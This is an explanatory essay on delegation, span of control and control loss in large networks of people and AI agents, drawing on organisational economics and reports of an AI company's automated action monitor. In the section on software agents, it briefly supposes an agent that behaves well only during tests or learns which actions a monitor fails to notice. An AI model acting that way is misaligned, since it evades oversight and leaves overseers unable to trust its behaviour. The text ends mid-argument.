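# Delegation and redundancy in governing large networks of automated systems and human operators

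## Central control, delegation and redundancy: the basic terms

A network of machines and people is under central control when a single person, office or program, called the centre, holds final authority over all of it. As armies, power grids, robot fleets and groups of AI programs grow, the centre can no longer attend to every part. It therefore delegates some decisions, keeps spare machines and people in case something fails, and sets up checks on work it no longer does itself. Each measure takes resources and changes what the centre can still see and command. Engineers, economists and students of organisation have worked on this problem for decades, mostly separately, and companies that run thousands of AI programs now face it too.

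### An invented fleet

A fictional company runs 1,000 delivery robots on the pavements of one city. Each robot is an automated agent, meaning a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without anyone approving each one. Ten human supervisors work the same eight-hour shift, and each oversees the 100 robots in one district and can intervene. The supervisors report to a director of operations, whose office is the centre. In this example, each robot meets 100 cases per shift that need a choice beyond plain driving, such as a blocked pavement, a broken crossing light or a customer who does not come to the door.

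That makes 100,000 cases a shift. If the director decided all of them herself, she would have less than a third of a second per case. Ten supervisors sharing the load would have just under three seconds per case. Suppose instead that the robots settle 99 of every 100 cases and escalate the other one, meaning they pass it to a person with more authority or knowledge. Each supervisor then receives 100 cases and has nearly five minutes for each. At that pace, the escalated cases fill the whole shift, leaving no time to check the 99,000 that the robots settled.

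### Four functions of control

Control over such a fleet consists of four functions, each of which the company can place at the centre or lower down. Someone sets goals and limits, such as delivering within 40 minutes, never exceeding 6 kilometres an hour and crossing roads only at marked crossings. A person or an automated system decides individual cases, such as whether a robot at a blocked pavement waits, takes a detour or turns back. The robot carries out the decision by driving. Finally, someone checks what the robots did against the goals and limits.

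The director can set the speed limit herself and leave every detour to the robots. She can also let each supervisor set the limit for a district, since one has steep hills and another has schools, while a single program at headquarters checks every robot's log. This second arrangement would look decentralised to someone who examined only the speed limits, and tightly centralised to someone who examined only the logs. Central control also need not be human control. The program at headquarters is a central checker with no person in it, while a supervisor who overrules one robot on one street is a person deciding locally.

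Delegation means giving a subordinate the authority to decide within stated limits. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes it from merely splitting a task into parts, because delegating also transfers authority and assigns responsibility for the outcome. By that standard, a robot that receives a route but must stop and ask at every obstacle has a task but hardly any delegated authority.

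*When AI builds itself* (June 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, describes a project that clearly separated the functions people kept from those they delegated. A group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which is roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, while the agents proposed the hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared findings with each other. The score measured how much of the gap was recovered between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week; the agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A problem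 with a fixed rubric is also among the easiest to delegate, because people have done much of the work of checking before the agents start.

Everyday programming at the company follows a looser version of the same split. Employees set the goals, Claude works out how to meet them, and an automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed change before it enters the company's code. People still set the goals, but this function is only partly central because the goals come from many employees rather than one office. When Anthropic ran the reviewer over past changes, it found that the reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

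### Span and layers

Span of control is the number of subordinates, human or automated, directly under one supervisor. A layer is one step of supervision between the centre and the units that do the work. If every supervisor has span *s*, the centre reaches *s* units through one layer, *s* × *s* through two, and *s* to the power *L* through *L* layers. To reach *N* units it therefore needs

*L* = log *N* / log *s*

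layers, rounded up to a whole number. With a span of 10 the centre directs 10 people, those 10 direct 100, and those 100 direct 1,000 robots, which makes three layers. The table gives the number of layers and, after it, the number of supervisors the whole structure needs, with the centre counted as one of them.

| Units to reach | Span of 5 | Span of 10 | Span of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 layers, 251 supervisors | 3 layers, 111 supervisors | 2 layers, 11 supervisors |
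| 30,000 | 7 layers, 7,501 supervisors | 5 layers, 3,334 supervisors | 3 layers, 304 supervisors |
| 1,000,000 | 9 layers, 250,001 supervisors | 6 layers, 111,111 supervisors | 3 layers, 10,101 supervisors |

The number of layers grows slowly with the size of the network. At a span of 10, a network a thousand times larger needs only three more layers. The number of supervisors grows in proportion to the network, at about one for every *s* − 1 units, where *s* is the span, so a hierarchy of people becomes expensive while it still has few layers.

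The delivery company, with its ten supervisors and one director, matches the entry for 1,000 units and a span of 100. To reduce the span to 10, it would have to hire another 100 people. It could instead add a middle layer of 100 orchestrators, AI agents that divide a task among other agents and combine the results, each in charge of ten robots. Each supervisor would then have ten direct subordinates, and the district's 100 robots would be one level further from the supervisor. Such automated middle layers already exist at Anthropic, where agents can delegate hours of work to other agents.

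A wide span leaves little attention for each subordinate, and one person can operate only a limited number of robots or agents at once, a limit roboticists call fan-out. An extra layer adds delay and control loss, which is the part of the centre's intention that disappears as orders and reports pass through. Drawing on research into human organisations, Tomašev and colleagues argue that the right span depends on the goal, the field and the relative importance of cost and reliability, so critical tasks may justify close and expensive oversight, while routine ones can do with less. They say it is not yet established how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate.

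### Four forms of network

In the simplest form, a single centre decides every case. An airport control tower works in nearly this way. Pilots fly the aircraft, but in normal operation none takes off or lands without clearance from the tower. This works because a runway handles only about one aircraft a minute even at its busiest, whereas the 1,000 delivery robots produce more than 200 cases a minute.

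A hierarchy divides decisions among layers, each with authority over the one below. Armies are the standard example, and they use narrow spans. With a span of four, the formula gives five layers for 1,000 people. A United States Army infantry battalion, which has up to about 1,000 soldiers, also has five layers: fire team, squad, platoon, company and battalion.

In a federation, units with their own centres and no common superior agree on rules for what passes between them. The operators of continental Europe's high-voltage grids are one example. Each runs the control rooms for its own territory, and none can switch a neighbour's lines. Power lines join their grids at a shared frequency of 50 hertz, so a disturbance in one territory reaches the others, and common rules bind all the operators.

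Networks of peers go further by having no central controller. In the Bitcoin payment network, thousands of computers each check every new entry in the record of payments against the same rules, and none can order another to accept one. Losing any single computer has little effect. The drawbacks are that all the computers repeat the same work and nobody has the authority to correct a mistaken payment or halt the network.

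Real organisations mix these forms. The delivery company is a hierarchy internally, but if it shares charging stations with a competitor under a joint contract, it is part of a federation for that purpose. When two robots meet at a narrow gate and use a fixed rule to decide which goes first, they act as peers.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) classify systems of AI agents by who governs them rather than by their structure. Under what they call singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system alone, as with an insurer's internal pipeline for processing claims. Such a system can have a single centre or a hierarchy. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, and each gives up the power to act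 on the whole system alone. In open environments, such as the public internet, agents operate with no central authority, and any governance comes from many bodies at once.

Their main claim is that the available controls, and who can use them, differ across these settings. A company that can shut down any agent in its own pipeline cannot do the same to a supplier's agent in a shared marketplace, however well it manages its own agents. The work is a framework built from existing research and consultation with practitioners, so it identifies where control ends but does not measure how often that causes harm. It does show that the formula for span and layers holds only if every unit accepts orders from above, and in a federation or among peers many do not.

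Tomašev and colleagues adopt the view from organisation theory that no structure is best everywhere. They argue that fixed hierarchical checks can work in stable conditions, while uncertain conditions need people to step in as cases arise rather than at checkpoints planned in advance.

### How delegation, redundancy and oversight pull against each other

Redundancy means having more than one component or person that can perform the same function. The delivery company can buy spare robots, give each robot a second camera, or train every supervisor to take over a neighbouring district. However, two directors who issue different speed limits do not back each other up unless a rule determines whose limit applies. A duplicate also helps less if it fails for the same reasons as the original. This concern applies to Anthropic's use of Claude to review code that Claude wrote.

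Delegation saves the centre's attention and speeds up decisions, but the centre must then oversee how its subordinates use their authority, which uses up some of the attention and time saved. Redundancy protects against the failure of one part, but it adds parts to configure, watch and reconcile when they disagree. If the centre still approves everything, it loses most of the benefit of delegating, and spare robots only lengthen the queue for approval.

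### The present scale

AI companies already run fleets larger than the invented one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. Soni's Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives Anthropic's own count of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August.

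At a span of control of 10 subordinates per supervisor, a human hierarchy over 30,000 agents would need five layers and more than 3,000 supervisors. Anthropic instead uses a central monitoring program that, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, checks every action directly before it is executed, usually within seconds. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 in total. Reviewing the month's decisions at ten seconds each would have taken about 17,000 people working full time. A separate system examines activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 go to humans.

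So checking at Anthropic is central and almost entirely automated, while the agents carry out most of the work and make a growing share of the decisions. A low rate of blocking is not enough on its own to show that the checking works well, because the agents could seldom do anything wrong or the monitor could miss much of what they do wrong.

People have become the scarce part of the network. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, the company's study of its own workforce, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half of the working week. Employees have responded by building tools that make the agents' work easier to see, and by spending time monitoring the agents rather than doing the tasks themselves.

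## How central control weakens as an organisation grows

The centre can lose control of a growing organisation even when everyone in it is loyal and competent. Orders and reports change a little each time someone passes them on. Information takes longer to reach the top, and some of what people on the ground know never gets there. Decisions also take longer to come back down.

### Distortion through layers

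Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, asked whether small distortions accumulating over many layers could explain why firms stop growing. He drew on experiments in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass stories and pictures along a chain. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) recounts one in which eighteen people redrew an owl, each copying the previous drawing, and the last one drew a recognisable cat. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, yet participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. Unlike the participants, managers can usually ask questions or look at the original, so the experiments show how copying goes wrong but are weak evidence of how much information a real chain of command loses.

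Williamson's model assigns a number *a*, between 0 and 1, to each link between a superior and a subordinate. It is the share of the superior's intention that the subordinate actually carries out. Count *n* levels of people, from the centre at the top to the workers at the bottom. They have *n* − 1 links between them, which are the layers of the earlier formula. With a span of *s*, the bottom level holds *s*ⁿ⁻¹ workers, and a share *a*ⁿ⁻¹ of the centre's intention survives the trip down to them. If one perfectly directed worker produces *θ* units, the useful output of the whole organisation is

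*Q* = *θ*(*as*)ⁿ⁻¹

Each new level multiplies the workforce by *s* but multiplies useful output only by *as*.

Once wages are counted, this loss of control limits how large an organisation can profitably grow. If workers earn *w*, and the managers on each level earn *b* times as much as the people directly below them, the total wage bill is roughly *wsⁿ*/(*s* − *b*), which grows by a factor of *s* with each new level. Revenue grows only by a factor of *as*, so eventually another level costs more than it brings in.

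An invented firm has a span of 8 and an *a* of 0.9. It earns 2 for each useful unit after paying for materials, pays its workers 1 per unit of working time, and pays managers 1.6 times as much as the people below them. One fully directed worker produces one unit.

| Links | Workers | Intention kept | Revenue after materials | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 512 | 73% | 746 | 640 | 106 |
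| 4 | 4,096 | 66% | 5,375 | 5,120 | 255 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 59% | 38,698 | 40,960 | −2,262 |

The firm does best with four links and 4,096 workers. If *a* rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the best size becomes nine links and about 134 million workers, far more than any company has ever employed. The model therefore gives a reason why a limit might exist, but finding the limit requires a very accurate value for *a*, and Williamson assumed his values instead of measuring them.

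### What a wider span costs

An organisation can keep more of the centre's intention by widening its spans, because it then needs fewer links. If each link preserves 90% of the intention, 4,096 workers with a span of 8 need four links and 66% survives (0.9⁴). With a span of 16 they need three links and 73% survives (0.9³). The difference in useful output is equivalent to about 300 workers. The wider span also cuts the number of supervisors, counting the centre, from 585 to 273.

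In an eight-hour day, a supervisor with eight subordinates has an hour for each, and one with sixteen has half an hour. The busier supervisor explains less, notices less, and catches fewer misunderstandings, so *a*, the share of the centre's intention that each link keeps, should fall. If *a* drops from 90% to below about 87% in the flatter organisation of 4,096 workers, that organisation keeps less of the centre's intention than the taller one. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn describe the same trade-off and leave open which structure is better, because that depends on how much goes wrong between layers and how much goes wrong when a supervisor divides her attention among more people. Williamson also wrote a version of his model in which *a* depends on the number of subordinates per supervisor.

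Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn then add time to the model. In their simulation, a boss gives orders, asks a subordinate for information, and bases her next orders on the answers, with a little distortion in every exchange. When her information is poor, she asks poorer questions, and the answers make her information poorer still. In eight of ten runs, each lasting 100 decision periods, control collapsed suddenly and never recovered. The same happened in the other two when the simulation ran for longer. They conclude that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable.

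That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the quality of the answers falls faster than the quality of the questions, which the two researchers justify from Bartlett's findings. In an earlier version, where the two fell in proportion, control went up and down but never collapsed. The researchers also assume that nobody else informs the boss, so an outside auditor or a customer's complaint cannot break the spiral. They call the model a gross simplification that proves nothing. It does capture a real difficulty, which is that a badly informed centre may not know enough to ask about what it is missing.

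### Monitoring people and measuring results

Distortion occurs between honest people, but Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, studied people who slack off when they can get away with it. They find that the number of levels in the hierarchy does not limit a firm's size if employees cannot tell when they are being monitored, but may limit it if they can.

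An employee who knows when the supervisor is watching needs to work only then. The supervisor likewise supervises only while her own boss is watching, so the losses multiply from layer to layer, much as they do in Williamson's formula. Employees and supervisors who cannot tell when they are being watched have to work all the time, which is also the logic behind random inspection.

Economists disagree about the result. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn hold that Camacho and White (1981), in *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size*, refuted it mathematically. In 2008, Goubko and Mishin's *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms* still treated it as part of the standard literature, alongside a model by Yingyi Qian in which profit keeps rising with the size of the firm. Goubko and Mishin's own model allows either outcome. Profit peaks at some size if a manager's cost to the firm rises more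 than proportionally with the size of the unit he controls, but may have no peak if the cost rises less than proportionally. They cite pay data that suggest the cost rises much more slowly than unit size, which would mean that real firms have no such limit. But their model assumes that managers observe their subordinates' effort perfectly and report it upward accurately, so it leaves out the distortion that Bartlett's chains demonstrated.

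The disagreement comes partly from treating shirking and misunderstanding as one problem. Surprise checks make people work harder, but they do not help a loyal employee who has misunderstood an order. Williamson expected control loss even when every subordinate wanted what the centre wanted, and Calvo and Wellisz's result does not rule this out.

The type of control also affects how well it passes down a hierarchy. The management scholar William Ouchi gathered 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments and distinguished between watching how people work and measuring what they produce. Control of outputs passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss, while control of behaviour showed almost no consistency between levels and seemed to depend on local conditions. Another study, of 78 department store companies, found that larger firms relied more on output measures.

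Williamson's single value of *a* therefore leaves out a large difference in how well kinds of instruction survive being passed down. The director of the delivery fleet can expect a target of 40 minutes per delivery to reach every supervisor intact, but supervisors in different districts will probably interpret an instruction to be considerate towards pedestrians differently. Relying on the target is risky because a robot can meet it by squeezing past people on a narrow pavement, and the delivery times will not show that. Ouchi's questionnaires cannot supply a value for *a* because they recorded how supervisors exercised control, not whether the results were what the centre wanted.

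### Delay

Even an undistorted message can arrive too late. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) models managers as information processors with limited capacity, and judges an organisation by how many processors it uses and how long it takes to act on information after receiving it.

Suppose an office must combine 1,024 reports into one total, and a clerk can read one report, or one colleague's subtotal, per minute. A single clerk needs 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours. Thirty-two clerks can each add up 32 reports in 32 minutes and then combine their subtotals in pairs. After five one-minute rounds, one total remains, so the job takes 37 minutes. With 512 clerks it takes 11 minutes, and hiring more would not make it faster. Each time the number of reports doubles, even an office with unlimited staff needs another minute.

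In a real organisation, each layer adds days or weeks of delay rather than a minute, and the world changes meanwhile. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, find that a larger decision-maker can pool different risks and share information and costs, but that processing delays crowd recent information out of its decisions. Van Zandt, in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, shows that letting lower offices decide makes larger hierarchies worthwhile, but that in a big enough hierarchy the top office still costs more than its work is worth. The best size for a hierarchy is smaller when its surroundings change faster.

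Patacconi (2009), in *Coordination and delay in hierarchies*, breaks the delay of a whole organisation into a sum:

delay = *ηw* + *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … 

*w* is the amount of work that reaches one worker, *η* is the time she needs per unit, and each *t* is the time one manager on a given layer spends coordinating subordinates. Only one manager per layer counts because managers on the same layer work simultaneously. Coordination takes time, but with less of it, workers duplicate more of each other's work, which increases *w*.

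Suppose each of the 4,096 workers would have one hour of work if nobody duplicated anything, and imperfect coordination adds 10% at every layer. If a manager needs two hours to coordinate a group of any size, the organisation takes about 9.5 hours with a span of 8 and 7.3 hours with a span of 16. If the manager instead needs 15 minutes for each subordinate, a span of 8 still takes 9.5 hours, but a span of 16 takes 13.3. Flattening the hierarchy saves time only if a manager can coordinate a larger group without spending proportionally longer on it.

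Theorists disagree about whether urgency makes hierarchies taller or flatter. In *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* (1979), Keren and Levhari assume that each subordinate adds to a manager's workload, and find that urgency makes hierarchies taller and narrower. Patacconi assumes a fixed coordination time and allows for large gains from specialisation, and finds that urgency makes hierarchies wider and flatter. He points to American corporations, which had cut layers over the preceding 20 years while more managers came to report directly to the top. In 2002 Jeffrey Immelt, then head of General Electric, split its finance arm into four businesses whose leaders would deal directly with him, and said he did so to speed up decisions.

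In the 1960s, competition forced Boeing to develop airliners faster. It cut the first phase of product development from four years for the 727 to four months for the 747, which led to information overload. Boeing responded mainly by setting up liaison staff and task forces so that departments could coordinate directly instead of sending everything up and down the hierarchy. It kept its functional departments, but influence moved down the hierarchy for a time.

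### Local knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that many relevant facts are never sent to the centre, whereas models of delay assume that they are. He was writing against central planning of whole economies. In his account, much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as a machine that stands idle this week, a worker whose skills nobody is using, or a cargo ship about to sail half empty. The person who knows such a fact can act on it at once, but a planning office that works from statistics cannot, because statistics combine things that differ in the details that matter.

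Hayek thought that the person on the spot also needs information from outside, because someone who knows only her own surroundings cannot fit her decisions into the larger economy. He thought that prices supplied this information, which no office could have compiled in time. When tin becomes scarcer, its price rises and users everywhere economise on it, although hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

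Inside a single organisation there is usually no such price, so someone has to choose what to report. A supervisor in the delivery fleet may know that one school holds its sports day on Friday and that parents will block the pavement from noon. Headquarters has a form for reporting broken crossing lights, but not for sports days. She could telephone, but ten supervisors with ten such facts each day would soon use up the director's attention. Williamson described the same limit for the head of a growing firm, who can take in information about new parts of the business only by giving up detail about the old ones.

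Cheap sensors weaken part of Hayek's argument. A modern headquarters can store every robot's camera footage, which was impossible in 1945, and a program can search it for blocked pavements. But the footage shows the crowd only after it has formed, whereas the supervisor knew about it in advance. Even with everything recorded, someone must still recognise which details matter. In Luis Garicano's model of expertise in firms, workers do this by passing up only the problems they cannot solve.

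### Ashby's law and the claim that human oversight must fail

In the 1950s, the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described a limit on control by counting the different disturbances that can strike a system, the responses its controller can make, and the outcomes that can result. He called each of these numbers a variety. His law of requisite variety states that if no response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

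Suppose a delivery robot can meet 12 kinds of obstruction and its supervisor has three commands. Under Ashby's condition, each command can produce a given outcome for at most one obstruction, so three commands can produce it for at most three. Twelve obstructions therefore lead to at least four different outcomes. To get the same outcome every time, such as a delivery on schedule, the supervisor needs 12 commands.

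The division applies only when the result of a command depends on which obstruction the robot has met. The command "stop and wait beside the wall" may leave the robot in the same safe place for all 12 obstructions, in which case one response covers them all. A supervisor with few commands can therefore keep the fleet safe even though she cannot keep it on schedule.

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, a proposal for governing AI agents in companies, draw a far stronger conclusion from the law. They argue that the variety of agents' behaviour multiplies with the number of agents, the tools they can use and their freedom to act, while human capacity stays fixed, so that unaided human oversight fails mathematically and no improvement in management can rescue it. They express the requirement as

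*H*(*O*) ≥ *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*O*)

where *H* is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. *H*(*A*) is the unpredictability of what the agents do, *H*(*O*) that of the overseers' responses, and *H*(*A*|*O*) what remains unpredictable about the agents once the overseers' responses are known.

The inequality cannot support the claim, because it is always true. Its right-hand side measures how much information the responses contain about the agents' behaviour, which can never exceed the total information in the responses, *H*(*O*). Even a supervisor who sleeps through the whole shift meets the requirement, so it cannot distinguish effective oversight from ineffective oversight. Her responses never vary, so *H*(*O*) is zero, and they contain no information about the agents, so the right-hand side is also zero.

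Telukunta and colleagues offer a second inequality, in which human variety multiplied by the gain from tools such as automatic triage must at least equal the variety of the agents. Oversight could fail to meet this condition. To find out, a company would have to count the differences in behaviour that call for different responses, which can be far fewer than the things an agent might do. The company can also reduce the variety it has to oversee by restricting access to tools, which *The CASE Framework* lists among its recommended controls. An agent that takes five steps and can choose any of 20 tools at each has 3.2 million possible sequences. With only four tools, it has 1,024. If only one of those four can spend money, a supervisor who is concerned about spending can ignore every sequence that leaves it out.

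Restricting what agents may do rules out some useful sequences among the 3.2 million. It also does not reduce the variety within each tool, since an agent that can only send email can still write any email. The law does constrain a supervisor who wants to answer every action individually while the agents remain free to do anything. It constrains a centre much less if the centre narrows what agents may do or settles for a few broad responses. The practical argument against unaided oversight rests on the shortage of time in the delivery example, not on the law.

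### What data on firms show

If control loss limits the size of firms, it should affect their results. In *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, Canbäck (2004) looked for this effect in 1998 data on 784 American manufacturers with sales above $500 million. He tested a later, broader version of Williamson's theory, in which large firms suffer from alienated employees, insulated managers, weak incentives and distorted communication, while economies of scale and a good structure counteract these problems.

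The results supported most of the theory. The four problems together grew with firm size, and large firms did enjoy economies of scale. Firms with more insulated management, which Canbäck inferred from the company's age and its officers' tenure, grew markedly more slowly. Firms organised into divisions, whose headquarters can leave daily operations to the division heads, tended to do better than firms run as one unit, although that result was statistically weaker. Because these forces largely cancel out, size alone is a poor guide to a large firm's performance.

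Distorted communication, the part closest to Williamson's *a*, was the exception. Canbäck measured it by the number of hierarchical levels, which he had for 386 of the firms, and found no clear effect on performance. The estimated effect was negative for profitability and positive for growth, but chance could easily have produced both results.

This result does little damage to the theory, because the number of levels is a poor measure of distortion. Firms choose how many levels to have, and in Williamson's model those that lose little at each link can have more levels. A tall firm may therefore communicate unusually well. The result doesn't support the theory either. Canbäck also noted that no American business had more than a million employees and took this as a sign that limits exist, but Walmart has since grown to about two million, so any limit is now higher than a million.

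### Which assumptions carry over to software agents

Software differs most from Bartlett's chains in its ability to copy exactly. A program can forward the centre's order word for word through any number of layers, so transmission alone need not lose anything. Content is lost when an orchestrator rewrites the order as separate tasks, and again when each agent interprets its task. Reports can also reach the centre without passing through every layer. Anthropic's central monitor, for example, does not depend on what one agent reports to the next.

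Williamson's multiplication also assumes that each link loses a new part of what reaches it. This is reasonable for people, since those with different backgrounds misunderstand different things. But agents that run on the same AI model may all misread the same tenth of their instructions. Four links would then keep 90% of the centre's intention instead of 66%, but every agent would get the remaining tenth wrong in the same way, and probably none would notice.

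If the invented firm replaced its managers with programs that cost no more than its workers, its best size would rise from 4,096 workers to 32,768, which adds only one layer. Reducing the loss at each link from 10% to 5% had a far larger effect, so in this model the firm gains more by spending on clearer instructions than by saving on supervision.

Calvo and Wellisz's condition still applies to software agents, in a different form. They do not slack off for leisure, but an agent that could recognise a test could behave well only during tests. A monitor that checks every action leaves no unwatched moments, but it may still regularly fail to notice some kinds of action. An agent that learned which ones would be in the position of an employee who knows when the boss is away.

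Delay changes the most because agents can finish in seconds what takes a department days. In Patacconi's sum, the terms for software therefore shrink towards zero while the terms for people stay the same. If agents complete a task in 30 seconds and then wait two hours for a person to approve it, doubling their speed saves 15 seconds. The company saves far more time by deciding which tasks can go ahead without approval.

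## Delegation: which decisions to pass down and which to keep

A centre that wants to spend less time on approvals can start by delegating the most common cases. The economist Luis Garicano reached this conclusion in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), using a model in which everyone has the same goal. The conclusion changes when subordinates have their own goals, when some mistakes do far more harm than others, or when nobody can reach the centre.

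### Passing up the exceptions

In Garicano's model, each worker faces a stream of problems and produces something only if somebody solves them. Learning to solve a rare kind of problem takes as much effort as learning to solve a common one. A worker on her own therefore learns the most common kinds first, and stops when the next kind is too rare to be worth the effort. In a team, she can stop earlier and pass the remaining problems to a manager. The manager spends time on every problem she receives, even if she can't solve it.

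*Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014), a review of this research, uses a hypothetical swap to explain the best division of knowledge. Suppose the delivery robots could deal with broken crossing lights, which make up one case in 1,000, but had to ask their supervisors about blocked pavements, which make up one in 20. If robots and supervisors exchanged these tasks, the team would solve the same problems with the same amount of learning, but the robots would ask about one case in every 1,000 instead of 50. The best arrangement is therefore management by exception, in which workers settle the common problems and each level above them handles rarer ones.

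The model also gives the largest span that a supervisor can manage:

span = 1 / (share of cases escalated × time per escalated case)

The unit of time here is the interval between one case and the next, which is 4.8 minutes for a delivery robot. A supervisor in the original fleet receives 1% of cases and has one interval for each, so her span is 1 / (0.01 × 1), or 100 robots. If the robots escalated 2%, she could manage only 50. Raising the share of cases that the robots settle from 98% to 99% therefore doubles the number that one person can supervise.

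The same arithmetic gives the size of every level. Suppose 1,000 workers each face one problem per interval and solve 90% of them, the managers above them solve 90% of the rest, and each question takes a manager at either level half an interval. In each interval, 100 questions reach the managers and occupy 50 of them, and ten go on to the senior managers and occupy five.

Two of Garicano's assumptions matter for automated agents. The first is that it is hard to tell in advance who can solve a problem, so questions go up the hierarchy one level at a time. If a program can recognise a broken crossing light from the first camera image, the robot can contact the right specialist directly. The second is that a worker who lacks the answer knows that she lacks it. AI agents often don't know when they lack an answer. Tomašev and colleagues cite research showing that current models tend to be overconfident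 even when they are wrong. A robot that mistakes a closed road for an open one does not ask for help, so its error takes up none of the supervisor's time and does not appear in the formula.

### Evidence from firms

Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg (2015), in *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies*, compared the theory with records of French manufacturers from 2002 to 2007. Their sample covered about 90% of the sector's value added. They sorted employees by occupation into at most four layers, which were, from bottom to top, clerks and blue-collar workers, supervisors, senior staff, and salaried owners and directors. They used wages as a measure of knowledge.

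The theory predicts that a firm that grows a little will keep its existing layers and need people in all of them to know more, so average wages will rise in every layer. It predicts that a firm that grows a lot will add a manager at the top to handle the rarest problems. Everyone below can then know less, so average wages in the existing layers will fall. Caliendo and colleagues found both patterns in every layer, whatever the number of layers in the firm, and found the reverse in firms that shrank. Firms that added a layer lowered average wages by changing who worked in each layer, not by cutting anyone's pay, and they tended to hire people with less experience.

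These findings fit Garicano's model but do not show that it explains them. Firms that add a layer usually grow faster and hire more newcomers, who tend to earn less, and this could produce part of the same pattern. Caliendo and colleagues also had data on wages and occupations but not on who made which decisions. Their theory still complicates the earlier formula for span and layers, which kept the span fixed. When a firm adds a layer and its lower-level employees know less, they ask more questions, so each existing manager can supervise fewer of them.

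A survey of about 1,000 firms by Nicholas Bloom, Garicano and colleagues looked more directly at who made decisions. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report that firms with better communication networks left fewer decisions to workers and plant managers, while firms with software that gave employees more information, such as computer-aided design, left more decisions to them. Bloom and his colleagues did not claim that the technology caused this difference, but the theory predicts it. A faster video link would make it easier for the delivery robots to ask a supervisor, while better maps on board would reduce their need to ask.

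### Formal and real authority

A subordinate may know more than the centre and also want something different. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A principal with formal authority can always overrule her subordinate. But if he has studied the question, she has not, and their aims are reasonably close, she does best to approve his proposal, because her own uninformed choice could be much worse. He then has real authority, although she keeps formal authority.

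Suppose the delivery company needs new plans for its districts. The plan that is best for the company earns it $100 a day. The district supervisor prefers a plan that is easier to run and earns the company $80. The director has time to study half the districts. If neither the director nor the supervisor studies a district, nothing changes there. Assume that the supervisor's chance of finding his plan is proportional to what he gains by looking for it.

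If the director keeps the right to decide, the supervisor's work matters only in the half of cases she has not studied, so he has a 50% chance of finding his plan. She can expect $50 from her own plans (half of $100) and $20 from his (half of half of $80), or $70 in total.

If the director gives him the right to decide, he can always carry out a plan he finds. If he finds nothing, there is still a 50% chance that she has found one. If her plan is worth a fifth as much to him as his own, he gets a tenth of the possible benefit on average without finding a plan. Finding one gains him the other nine-tenths, and his chance of doing so rises to 90%. The director can now expect $77, with $72 from his plans and $5 from hers. She earns more by delegating, even though the company gets its second-best plan more often.

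The director should instead keep the decision if her plan is worth four-fifths as much to the supervisor as his own. He then has less to lose from her decision, so delegation raises his chance of success only to 60%, and her expected return falls to $68. Aghion and Tirole conclude that delegation is most useful for decisions that matter more to the subordinate than to the principal, especially where being overruled would hurt the subordinate.

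Real authority can also move down without anyone choosing to delegate. This happens when a principal has too many subordinates to study all their proposals, when a decision is urgent, or when several superiors must agree before they can intervene. Aghion and Tirole describe an overloaded principal who approves many projects she would have rejected had she understood them.

Only part of this theory applies to AI agents. A company can make an agent investigate a question by assigning it more computing time, so it doesn't need to protect the agent from being overruled. The difference between formal and real authority still applies. An engineer who approves an agent's long code change without reading it has formal authority, but the agent has determined what goes into the product. A list of decisions that require human approval therefore shows who has the right to decide, but may greatly overstate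 how much people control.

### Asking for information or giving up the decision

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Wouter Dessein, 2002) shows why the centre can do better by delegating a decision than by asking the subordinate what he knows and then deciding for itself.

Suppose a street is blocked and the question is how long the robots should wait before taking a detour. The best waiting time for the company is equally likely to be anything from zero to 60 minutes, and only the local supervisor can tell what it is. He dislikes detours and wants the robots to wait six minutes longer than the director would. The loss from a wrong waiting time grows with the square of the error in minutes.

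If the supervisor decides, the wait is always six minutes too long, so the average squared error is 36. If the director decides without asking, her best choice is 30 minutes, which gives an average squared error of 300.

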